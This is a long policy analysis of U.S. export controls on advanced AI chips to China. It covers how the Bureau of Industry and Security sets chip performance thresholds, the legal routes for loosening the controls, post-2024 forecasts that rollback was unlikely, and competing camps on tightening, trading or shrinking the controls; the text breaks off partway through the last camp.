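# Whether U.S. Chip Export Controls Can Be Rolled Back Under the Second Trump Administration, and How Their Costs Could Be Reduced

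## How U.S. chip export controls work and who can loosen them

The United States restricts the sale to China of its most advanced computer chips and of the machines that make them. The restrictions began to build up in 2018 and grew much wider in October 2022. Successive administrations have said their main aims are to keep American computing power out of China's military and surveillance systems and to preserve an American lead in artificial intelligence (AI), which runs on these chips. The executive branch wrote almost all of the chip controls as regulations and can rewrite them without a vote in Congress. After the presidential election of November 2024, many observers nonetheless judged that no administration could undo the controls, and that the practical question was how to reduce their harm to American industry and security. That judgment is partly about politics, but as a matter of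 law it is weak.

### Agencies, rules and lists

An export control is a rule that forbids sending a listed item, software or know-how to certain places or buyers without a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. These rules are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which Congress passed as part of that year's defence bill. ECRA lets BIS keep a list of controlled items, require licences, prohibit unauthorised exports and take any other necessary step that the law does not forbid, but it does not set a performance threshold for chips.

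Export controls can apply to an item, its use, or its buyer. Item controls cover anything that meets a technical description on the Commerce Control List, which includes advanced AI chips under entry 3A090. End-use controls cover goods that may not otherwise need a licence but are destined for a use such as a Chinese supercomputer or an advanced chip factory. Buyer controls apply to named parties, chiefly through the Entity List, which lists companies and organisations to which specified exports need a licence. BIS combines these controls. If a chipmaking machine is useful only for advanced chips, BIS restricts its export to anywhere in China. If the machine can also make older chips, BIS restricts its export only when it is bound for particular uses or factories.

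The foreign direct product rule extends U.S. export controls to goods made abroad with U.S. technology, software or equipment, and leading chip factories everywhere depend on American equipment. In 2020 the first Trump administration used the rule to stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips designed by Huawei. A version from December 2024 can cover a chipmaking machine solely because it contains a chip made with American equipment. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, judged that this version could in principle reach every chipmaking machine in the world, including Chinese ones. BIS exempted exports from countries with equivalent controls of their own, an offer aimed at Japan and the Netherlands.

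As CSIS explained, the controls that newspapers call a ban consist of a licence requirement and a policy for judging applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, it judges each application on its merits against stated conditions. BIS can change either part without changing the other, so it can keep a chip on the control list and still approve large exports of it.

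### How BIS measures a chip

For AI chips the item control turns on a number called total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) contains the definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies it by 2 because each step counts as two operations. Chipmakers already count this way in their datasheets, so the score is the advertised speed times the bit length, which is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip handles several bit lengths, its highest score counts. The speed used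 must be "dense", meaning measured without the shortcut some chips use to skip zeros.

A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip's logic die in square millimetres. It catches small chips that stay under the main speed limit one by one but could do the same work in larger numbers. The October 2023 thresholds combine the two:

| TPP | Performance density | Entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
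| 4,800 or more | any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |

Chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres escape the entry if they score below 4,800.

Two Nvidia chips recur throughout the dispute over loosening. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rule. It performs 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16 bits, according to Tom's Hardware, and both routes give the same score:

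H20: 296 × 8 = 148 × 16 = 2,368

The H20's score of 2,368 is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. But a chip that scores above 1,600 is still controlled if its density, the score divided by the die area, reaches 3.2, so the H20 also needed a die larger than 740 square millimetres (2,368 ÷ 3.2). Nvidia met both tests by keeping the large die of its flagship H100 but giving up most of the speed.

The H200 is a full-strength chip of the same generation. The think tank behind IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) lists its 8-bit speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second:

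H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The H200 scores 6.7 times as high as the H20 and 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives a similar ratio between the H200 and the H20 but puts the H200 at nine times the permitted maximum. That figure appears to use the 1,600 floor, which gives a ratio of 9.9. These scores count only dense operations. The zero-skipping shortcut doubles the H200's advertised speed, and counting it would raise the chip's score above 31,000.

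TPP is only a rough measure of how useful a chip is. IFP's analysts object that it treats operations at different bit lengths as equivalent. By their figures, Nvidia's newer B300 scores 36,000 at 8 bits (4,500 × 8) and 54,000 at 4 bits (13,500 × 4). The higher score counts under the rule, although in December 2025 they knew of no leading company that was using the extra 4-bit speed for training. TPP also leaves out memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a finished model can produce answers. The H200 has about 1.2 times the memory bandwidth of the H20 (about 4.8 terabytes per second versus 4.0), but 6.7 times the TPP.

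A chip that scores below the thresholds can still require a licence. BIS can tell an individual company that it now needs one for a particular product or buyer, as it did for the H20 in 2025.

### The build-up from 2019 to January 2025

Controls on this scale are recent. In May 2019 the first Trump administration put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on the Entity List, and in 2020 it extended the foreign direct product rule to cover chips made for Huawei abroad. That December it added SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to the list, with a presumption of denial for items needed only to make chips at 10 nanometres or below. In October 2022 the Biden administration moved from targeting named companies to targeting China as a whole, restricting advanced AI chips, the equipment to make them, and the help Americans could give to advanced Chinese factories. Nvidia responded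 with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips (400 gigabytes per second instead of 600). A year later, BIS restricted both chips through the thresholds set out above.

The December 2024 package added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, and two new foreign direct product rules. By the law firm Morrison Foerster's count, it also covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment and made 140 additions to the Entity List. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule to regulate the worldwide spread of the most advanced AI models and large chip clusters. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the rule exempted 18 partner countries from licensing, capped the computing power that most others could buy, and kept the presumption that license applications for China, Russia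 and North Korea would be denied.

Congress did not vote on any of these steps. In *Chips, China and Choke Points*, Steinfeld gave this as one reason the foreign direct product rule appealed to the executive branch, which could apply it to chosen firms and sectors on its own. Officials who want to loosen the controls can also act without a vote in Congress.

### Six ways to loosen a control

| Route | Who decides | How fast | How a successor undoes it |
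| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New BIS rule | BIS, after other departments review it | Weeks; can apply on publication | Publishes another rule |
| Change of licensing policy | Same | Same | Publishes another rule, or refuses applications |
| Individual licence | BIS with State, Defense and Energy | No publication needed | Stops approving |
| Removal from the Entity List | A committee of departments, unanimously, or the president | Vote due within 30 days | Relists by majority vote |
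| Suspension | BIS | Weeks | Ends it early or lets it run out |
| Announced non-enforcement | BIS or the White House | The same day | Announces enforcement |

Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), American agencies normally have to publish a draft rule, take public comments and wait before the rule applies. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from those steps. When companies complained about this after October 2022, BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts. The exemption also applies when BIS relaxes a control. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 to China. The BIS rule *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*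 (2026) took effect 38 days later, on the day it was published. ECRA does require the president to notify one Senate and one House committee before any amendment to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and to explain it, but that provision sets no waiting period and gives the committees no veto.

That January rule changed licensing policy only. The H200 still needs a licence, but the rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth below a set limit. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues calculated in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that this change cuts the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. Their figure is best read as an upper limit on the loosening, because it counts the newly eligible chips as uncontrolled even though BIS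 can still refuse every application.

BIS can grant individual licences without issuing a rule. It decides with the other departments, and a department that objects can escalate the dispute, ultimately to the president. ECRA keeps most details of applications confidential, so the public may learn of an approval only from the company or the press. BIS used this route in August 2025 to clear the H20 for sale, on terms that gave the government 15 percent of the proceeds. Those terms raised a legal question because, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out, ECRA bars BIS from charging fees for licences and the Constitution bans export taxes. A successor administration can stop granting licences on its first day in office, but it cannot recall chips already running in a Chinese data centre, whichever of the six routes they were shipped under.

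Removing a company from the Entity List looks like the hardest route. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a committee of the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add a name by majority vote but needs unanimity to remove or modify one. The Bureau restated that requirement in November 2025, when it took entries off the list. One department can therefore block a removal in committee. But a department that loses the vote can appeal to two higher interagency boards and then to the president, whose decisions bind every department without unanimity. The unanimity rule therefore protects a listing when departments disagree and the president stays out of it, but not when the president wants the name removed.

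A suspended rule stays in the EAR but does not apply for a limited time. BIS has long used a similar tool, the temporary general licence, which permits otherwise restricted trade for a limited period. The first Trump administration issued one for Huawei's suppliers and withdrew it in August 2020, and the October 2023 rule created another. A suspended control returns automatically when the period ends, so an administration that wants it gone has to keep renewing the suspension or repeal the rule.

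Announcing that a rule will not be enforced is the quickest way to loosen controls, but also the least secure. In May 2025 the administration announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. The Congressional Research Service lists the rule as rescinded. Yet the text of the EAR that CustomsMobile, a site that republishes customs regulations, checked on August 26, 2026 still had filing instructions for countries "subject to a per-country TPP allocation", the caps that the rule introduced. This surviving text does not prove that the whole framework remains in force, but it illustrates that announcing a change does not remove a rule from the regulations. An exporter who relies on such an announcement has a statement of the government's intentions, not a licence.

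### What courts can review, and what a statute changes

The section of ECRA that frees BIS from public comment also exempts its decisions from judicial review under the APA, the ordinary way to ask a court to strike down an agency's action as arbitrary. Companies must therefore sue on narrower grounds. BIS put Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, on the Entity List in July 2020 over forced labour, which the company denies. The company sued, arguing that BIS had acted *ultra vires*, that is, beyond any power the statute gave it, and sought a preliminary injunction. The trial court refused the injunction because the claim was unlikely to succeed, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022).

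Claims of that sort are still possible, as are constitutional ones, but both are hard to win. Steinfeld notes that judges defer heavily to the executive on national security, and that a company whose licence BIS refuses must appeal to BIS itself. Moloney (2025) thinks BIS's legal position is less secure than it looks. Courts have been limiting the power of agencies that rely on broad statutory language, and BIS justifies its listings with terms as broad as "national security", often slowly and with little explanation.

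If courts did rule against BIS, they would probably strike down its restrictions, since a narrower reading of the statute would leave it with less power to restrict exports. Anyone suing to stop a loosening would be in a worse position than Changji Esquel. A member of Congress or a rival company has no APA claim to bring, and would need both standing to sue and a specific command in the statute that the approval violated. ECRA has few such commands, one of which is its bar on licence fees.

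A control written into statute would be such a command. If Congress enacted the 4,800 threshold and prohibited sales above it, BIS could not license those sales, and a president who wanted to change the threshold would need a majority in both chambers. Opponents of an unlawful licence could also cite the statute's specific text in court, though they would still have to show standing. Congress could instead choose a weaker protection, such as leaving the threshold with BIS but requiring a waiting period or a vote before anyone relaxes it. Neither kind of protection covered the chip thresholds when the second Trump administration took office on January 20, 2025.

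## Why rollback was judged unlikely after the 2024 election

The law left the new president free to loosen the chip controls, but most of the lawyers, researchers and officials who published forecasts between October 2024 and May 2025 expected him to keep them, and many expected him to add more. Steinfeld was the bluntest, writing in May 2025, "Rescinding export controls in any way is a political dead end." His forecast was not wishful thinking, since the same article argues that the controls hurt American chip firms by cutting off the Chinese sales that fund their research, and that they push China to build up its own suppliers.

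### The forecasts

Two weeks after the election, the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Regulatory Outlook for International Trade Following the 2024 Election* (2024) called "aggressive" use of trade tools highly likely. It said Trump's expected appointments suggested he would keep the Biden administration's aim of the largest possible lead over China. Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expected a "steady ramp up on semiconductor export controls", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Trump's China Agenda Could Include Broader Outbound Investment Restrictions, Researchers Say* (2024). Analysts interviewed for Export Compliance Daily's *Trump Likely to Explore Expanding Export Controls Over Chip Tools, Analysts Say* (2024) thought Trump might extend the controls to less advanced chipmaking tools, particularly if he was willing to press the Dutch and Japanese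 governments harder than Biden had.

Other law firms agreed on the direction. Skadden told clients in January 2025 to plan for a "likely expansion" (*In the US and Europe, Export and Import Controls May Be Expanded*). In March, Foley & Lardner was more guarded. It took Trump's delay of the shutdown of TikTok, the Chinese-owned app, as a hint that he might also rebalance the chip controls. But it warned that both parties in Congress and the China hawks in his own administration would resist any significant relaxation for advanced chips, though it did not say they would succeed in blocking it.

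Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, made the most specific prediction. On January 13, 2025, the day the White House unveiled the AI Diffusion Rule, he said in an interview for Bloomberg News' *Biden Aide* that the incoming administration might adjust the rule's parameters but would probably keep its core. He said he would be surprised if they concluded after 120 days that "we really don't need this at all". This was a bold forecast, because the rule was new, covered most of the world and already had powerful opponents. Nvidia was lobbying hard against it, and Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, was looking at ways for Congress to overturn it.

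Sullivan was also an advocate. Export Compliance Daily's *Biden's Nat'l Security Adviser to Trump* (2025) reported that he used one of his last public appearances in office to urge the new administration to keep restricting technology sales to China. He sounded less certain in The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026). He said he had expected the chip controls to continue and be refined, and found it "somewhat of a surprise" when the administration moved the other way, but he also said he had always thought both a "grand bargain" with China and an almost unlimited trade war were possible. This 2026 recollection is weaker evidence of what he believed than the January 2025 interview, in which he mentioned no such range of outcomes.

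For the first few months the news fitted the forecasts, and anyone writing in May had little other evidence. In February, Hawkins, Koc and Leonard (2025) reported that Trump officials had met their Japanese and Dutch counterparts about stopping engineers from Tokyo Electron and ASML, two major makers of chipmaking equipment, from servicing machines in China. In April, news that the White House had shelved a plan to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip surprised many in the industry, who had expected tighter controls (Fortune, 2025). Within days, Nvidia announced a $5.5 billion charge tied to H20 exports.

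### Why they expected the controls to last

Rollback was judged unlikely mainly because both parties in Congress supported the controls. In February 2025 Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote a joint letter asking for controls on the H20. They were reacting to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had released an AI model the month before that rivalled leading American ones. Steinfeld cites the letter as evidence that competition with China remained a priority for both parties. Gibson Dunn noted that two House committees had already gone further by calling for a "policy of denial" on all exports to China of items controlled for national security.

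But members of Congress can agree about China without passing a law about it. Gertz's colleague Emily Kilcrease pointed this out in November 2024 about a related policy, limits on American investment in Chinese technology, which lawmakers had tried for months to widen without agreeing on how. A year later ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) argued that both administrations had acted on chips with "little bipartisan buy-in from Congress", so the policy remained subject to the whims of each president. Many members of both parties did want strict controls, but none of them had to vote for any. A letter from two senators makes a licence politically harder to grant but does not stop BIS from granting it.

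The forecasters also looked at the appointees. Marco Rubio, whom Trump was expected to nominate as secretary of state, had called for a blanket presumption of denial on sales of "critical technology" to anyone in China. The State Department has a say in licences and listings, and Gibson Dunn expected its reviewers to take a harder line under Rubio. Howard Lutnick, the nominee for commerce secretary, would oversee BIS. At his confirmation hearing he complained that DeepSeek had used Nvidia chips and said, "It's got to end," as The Economist reported in *Ground control to Jensen Huang*. Gertz had made part of his forecast conditional on who filled the political posts at Commerce, and Lutnick's testimony seemed to meet that condition. The weakness in this reasoning is that these officials answer to the president, so their views are most useful for predicting the decisions he leaves to them.

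Trump's first-term record also made rollback seem unlikely, above all the measures against Huawei and SMIC. Gibson Dunn added lesser-known steps, such as ending a licence exception for civilian buyers in China and ceasing to treat Hong Kong as a separate destination. Biden had built on these measures, so the policy appeared continuous across both parties' presidencies. Robert Shaw, an export control specialist at the Middlebury Institute, said in Medill on the Hill's *Sullivan reiterates de-risking instead of decoupling Chinese trade, underscores export controls* (2024) that policy on China had kept "essentially on a similar vector" since Obama.

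However, CSIS observed that the first Trump administration made its major changes to chip controls in its final months. In 2020, it extended the foreign direct product rule for Huawei and listed SMIC. A forecast based on 2020 would have the second term start with a hard line, but the record of 2018 and 2019 was quite different.

The political risk of seeming weak on China was harder to document. Steinfeld calls the controls "politically popular" but offers no polling. The forecasters relied on the behaviour of politicians, who competed to sound tougher after DeepSeek's success. A president who loosened the controls then would have invited the charge that he had armed a rival. But DeepSeek's success was also an argument for loosening them, since it could suggest that the controls had failed. Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology,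 told Fortune (2025) in January that Nvidia might use it to persuade Trump that the controls "are just holding back U.S. industry" and that he should revoke them. She opposed revoking them, which she thought would be a "huge victory" for China.

Finally, the controls faced no organised public opposition. Their direct losses fall on a small number of companies, and few voters would notice if a chip designer sold less in China. Even the companies had mostly kept their objections quiet. According to Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025), Nvidia had often left advocacy to trade associations, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had stayed out of the 2024 campaign and declined in December to criticise new controls on chipmaking equipment. Sullivan told Bloomberg News that corporate leaders "by and large" accepted the need for restrictions,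 and that this would make it "extremely hard" to turn the United States away from them.

This was probably the weakest of the reasons. An organised public matters when a change needs votes, but the controls could be loosened without any, so a single company with access to the president could be enough. The first sign of this came before the forecasting period ended. In April, the White House dropped its planned H20 restrictions after Nvidia promised new investment in American data centres, according to a source quoted in OPB's *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's H20 chip crackdown* (2025).

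### The case for expecting a deal

Some observers had expected Trump to bargain with the controls. *Biden vs. Trump*, published by the consulting firm The Asia Group while Biden was still running, called Trump's first-term approach "transactional" and focused on individual companies. It said that a second Trump administration might "impose or withdraw restrictions" to serve other priorities such as trade negotiations. The firm also expected more regulation and a longer Entity List whoever won, so it predicted only that individual restrictions could be negotiated, not that the controls would be loosened overall.

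The first term offered two precedents. The first involved ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company that had settled with the U.S. government in March 2017 over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. In April 2018 BIS found that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible and had paid them bonuses. BIS activated a denial order, a penalty that bars a company from receiving American exports, which soon brought ZTE to the edge of bankruptcy. Xi Jinping, China's leader, appealed to Trump personally, as Steinfeld recounts. Four weeks after the order, Trump (2018), in *Tweets of May 13, 2018*, announced that he and Xi were working to get ZTE "back into business fast", explaining, "Too many jobs in China lost". Fortune (2018) reported that Kevin Wolf, the former Commerce official who had launched the case, said he was "speechless".

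In exchange for lifting its ban on ZTE, the Commerce Department (2018) required a $1 billion penalty, another $400 million in escrow, a new board, and ten years of monitoring by a compliance team answerable to BIS. The department lifted the ban in July, about three months after imposing it. It did so despite "bipartisan hostility" in Congress, where members were backing legislation to restore the ban, according to the legal alert *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE* (2018).

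Huawei's reprieve was faster and much narrower. BIS listed the company in May 2019. Six weeks later, after meeting Xi at the G20 summit in Osaka, Trump said he had agreed to let Huawei buy American products "At the request of our High Tech companies and President Xi" (Trump 2019, *Tweets of June 29, 2019*). He announced in the same tweets that trade talks had reopened. At his press conference, he limited the offer to equipment "where there is no great national emergency problem with it" (quoted in Converge Digest, *Trump allows US tech shipments to Huawei*).

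The legal change was small. Huawei stayed on the Entity List under a presumption of denial, as JD Supra's *Huawei Remains on the BIS Entity List* explained. The temporary general licence for its suppliers covered only what was needed to keep existing networks and devices running and secure, according to *Trump Administration Further Extends Huawei Temporary General License* (2019). In May 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) extended that licence for the last time, to August 13.

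Neither case closely matches the chip controls. The ZTE order punished one company for breaking a settlement, so lifting it did not change general policy toward China. The Huawei concession made little formal difference and did not last. The two cases are stronger evidence of how Trump makes decisions. Both times he acted after a personal appeal from Xi, with trade talks in mind, and against the wishes of China hawks in Congress.

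Gibson Dunn also saw reasons the administration might hold back, although its outlook stressed aggressive controls. It named Xi's intervention over Huawei and China's growing ability to retaliate, for instance by withholding critical minerals, and said that a grand bargain could ease many restrictions. Beijing seemed to be preparing for one. In December 2024 it opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia and banned exports of rare minerals to the United States. An HSBC economist quoted in Dawn's *China eyes negotiations as Trump threatens new tariffs* read these moves as an "opening bid" in a negotiation. Interconnected had been considering the possibility of such a deal since the election, though the idea at first "felt too speculative", as it wrote in *Contours of a US-China Tech Grand Bargain*.

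### Three claims inside the forecast

"The controls will stay" can mean three different things, and the forecasters often moved between them without saying so. Each needs its own test.

| Claim | What would refute it | What would not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No full repeal | BIS ends the licence requirement for sending advanced AI chips to China, or the one for advanced chipmaking equipment, with no equivalent in its place | Repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule alone, since the main China controls are older |
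| No narrowing at all | One step that leaves a China control looser than it was on January 20, 2025, such as a higher threshold, an easier licensing policy, or licences for chips that BIS would previously have refused | Lifting a restriction that the administration itself added after that date |
| Continued tightening | More than 14 months without a new rule that widens the China controls, or new restrictions that the loosening outweighs | A few quiet months at the start of a term |

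The 14 months come from the pace Gertz expected to continue. BIS issued its major packages in October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, and the longer gap was just under 14 months. Sullivan's prediction about the AI Diffusion Rule needs a separate test because it concerned a worldwide rule and included a date. The prediction fails if the administration had decided by mid-May 2025 to drop the rule outright.

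Steinfeld's sentence covers the second claim if "in any way" is read literally. He also wrote that policy seemed likely to stay "on the same trajectory", and an easier licensing policy would depart from that even if it did not "rescind" anything. Gertz, Gibson Dunn and Skadden mainly made the third claim. The Asia Group accepted the third claim and doubted the second, which is consistent because BIS can add Chinese companies to the Entity List in the same month that it licenses a faster chip.

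The reasons for the forecast support its three claims to different degrees. Opposition in Congress and the fear of looking weak are mainly obstacles to full repeal, which BIS would have to publish and the president would have to defend. They are much less of an obstacle to an individual licence, which BIS can grant confidentially. Hawkish appointees make new restrictions more likely, but they cannot prevent an exception that the president wants. The ZTE and Huawei reprieves are mainly evidence against the second claim, because in both cases Trump gave relief to one company and left the wider system of controls in place.

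## Three views: tighten the controls, trade on them, or shrink them

Most of the forecasts were about what Trump would do with the chip controls. By the end of 2026, there were three main camps on what he should do. The first wants to keep the controls and close the gaps in them. The second wants to license sales of older chips to China and get something in return. The third thinks most of the controls do more harm than good and would shrink them to a small core. The camps do not follow party lines. A Republican president approved chip sales to China, while the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee has demanded that the door to China "be slammed shut".

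### Keep the controls and close the loopholes

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in a policy statement of July 27, 2026, that "we should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that Anthropic also called for stronger action against smuggling.

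Amodei's reasoning starts from his January 2025 forecast that extremely powerful AI could arrive by 2026 or 2027 and give whichever country had it a large military advantage. ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief that takes no side, explains that a Chinese company might develop such a model itself or copy one, but the model would have little effect until people ran it, and running it across an economy or an army takes a great many chips. With fewer chips, China would therefore have less AI in use, even if its best model were as good as America's. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said that money was never his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

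On this reasoning, the controls need to work only during the few years when a lead matters most. DeepSeek's success only partly weakens the argument. A more efficient model needs fewer chips, but a country with more chips can still run more copies of it.

The rest of the case is about leaks in the controls. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Derek Scissors and Audrye Wong (2026) of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, argue that Washington cannot claim to want to win the AI race while "knowingly and aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit". David Feith (2026), who served in both Trump administrations, told the Senate Banking Committee in June that recent news of smuggling and loopholes suggested "vast quantities" of the most advanced American AI technology had reached China. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, pointed in December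 to reports that Chinese developers also use advanced chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren also worry about what Nvidia does inside China. In May 2025 they wrote to Huang that a facility the company was planning in Shanghai would help China "build cutting-edge semiconductor capacity". Reason's *Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks Attack Nvidia for Expanding Its Chinese Facility* replied that the senators had misdescribed the site, and that obeying the export rules should gain a company Congress's trust. By December 2026 Warren was also blaming the government, telling the Banking Committee that Huang had put national security at risk for profit and asking "why our government let him do that".

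Some conservatives are just as critical of the sales. Oren Cass of American Compass, a think tank that wants a more active industrial policy, told Congress that the country was about to give away crucial technology because chief executives think they can win in China and "investors want to make a quick buck". He wants Congress to take charge of export policy.

The leaks make this view hard to test. When Chinese AI improves, people who want tighter controls can credit smuggled and rented chips, while critics can say the controls have failed. Telling which is right would require a good count of the chips that got through.

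Critics also say that the controls push China to do without American technology. In *Back & Forth 5*, a debate published by CSIS, the finance professor Macchiavelli calls them "a self-inflicted wound" because they reduce American leverage and make China more independent. He cites Huawei's 2023 phone and DeepSeek's model, but acknowledges that there is "little to no empirical evidence" on how large the effect is.

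His opponents in that debate, Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS, accept that controls push China to innovate around them. They reply that Beijing was pursuing self-sufficiency before the current controls, through plans such as "Made in China 2025". They judge the controls by whether China would have advanced faster without the controls, and they think it would have, citing Chinese AI developers who pay double the market price for smuggled chips. They add that the time gained is valuable only if the United States uses it to invest and innovate.

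The strength of that reply depends on how soon powerful AI arrives. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, doubts that the controls will work in the long run. If the important advances take ten years or more, China will probably have its own advanced chips by then, and the controls will mainly have cost American companies revenue. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, thinks the restrictions will help China win in the long term "unless AI does something in the short-term". Amodei's answer is his forecast, which includes dates, so each year that passes without a decisive advantage for the leading country strengthens Thompson's objection.

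### Sell older chips and get something for them

According to Triolo's *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, Huang and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, persuaded Trump to allow H200 sales in December 2025. They had argued that the United States should sell China less advanced chips to keep its AI developers "addicted" to American technology. By then, the H200 was more than 18 months behind Nvidia's best chip.

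The word "addicted" refers to the difficulty of switching chips. Programmers write AI software for a particular maker's chips, and moving it to another maker's takes time and money. Huang says that nearly half of the world's AI developers are in China. Their work adds value to the system whose chips they use, either Nvidia's American one or a Chinese one that Huawei can then sell abroad. Huang told investors in May 2025, "Shielding Chinese chip makers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad." In remarks he prepared for two House committees on December 1, 2026, he compared AI chips to 5G mobile networks, where he thinks the United States let China take the lead. He said that without American competition, Huawei would have a protected home market in which to expand its scale and standards.

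Supporters also argue that sales to China fund American research and jobs, and that companies doing business there learn what China's AI industry is doing.

The trade talks are another reason to sell. China dominates the processing of rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and missiles, and since April 2025 it has required export licences for seven of them. The United States can offer chips in exchange. Girishankar and Borman describe the administration's 2025 reversal on chips as a response to China's easing of its rare earth restrictions.

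Under the terms of the H200 licences, Washington approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and the chips pass through the United States on their way to China so that the government can collect a 25 percent tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has questioned how seriously Nvidia takes the export rules, according to Associated Press' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

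Huang's own position shifted in the last weeks of 2026. He resigned in November over an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that U.S. authorities are investigating for allegedly diverting chips to China. Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23, after input from "senior levels of the United States government". On December 3 he testified before the Senate Banking Committee. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he said that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics". *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." But he also said he had not believed that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and investigators have not established that it did.

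The shift is mostly about enforcement. Nvidia will now require some data centres outside the United States to use a tool that verifies where its chips are. In his written statement, Huang says that America should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers, that the government sets policy, and that no company can stop smuggling alone. He does not ask for sales to China. But he also says that the nation is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology, which is the premise of his case for selling, and when he addressed the House committees two days earlier, he defended licensed sales.

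The best evidence against the "addiction" argument is that China has restricted imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on American technology. In November 2026, Reuters reported that about 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each. In the quarter that ended in October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation. At that rate, it would sell $9.6 billion worth a year, less than a fifth of the $50 billion that Huang had said the Chinese market was worth. Nvidia then stopped shipping them without explaining why. *US-China: You Can't Addict Someone Who Wants Their Own Lab*, an article AEI published in November, sums up the problem in its title.

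Supporters of the sales make two arguments that do not depend on how many chips are sold. They say that even limited trade keeps American companies present in China and informed about it, and that licences may avoid the Chinese retaliation that blanket bans have provoked. Neither argument shows that Chinese developers will keep using American technology, which was the main benefit supporters promised. Huang's warning about a protected market for Huawei is similarly incomplete, because Beijing can protect that market whatever Washington permits.

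Girishankar and Borman fear that using the controls in trade talks makes them "transactional rather than principled", and so less effective. The administration's defence is, in effect, that it needed the rare earths. But once Beijing has won one concession on chips by withholding minerals, it has a reason to try again.

### Shrink the controls to a core

*Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, published in spring 2025 by the technology think tank ITIF, called cutting American companies off from the whole Chinese market "a cure worse than the disease". Like Steinfeld, it argues that losing Chinese sales leaves American companies with less money for research, because a chip company spends heavily on each new generation before selling any chips. The Chinese companies that take over those sales then have more money to spend.

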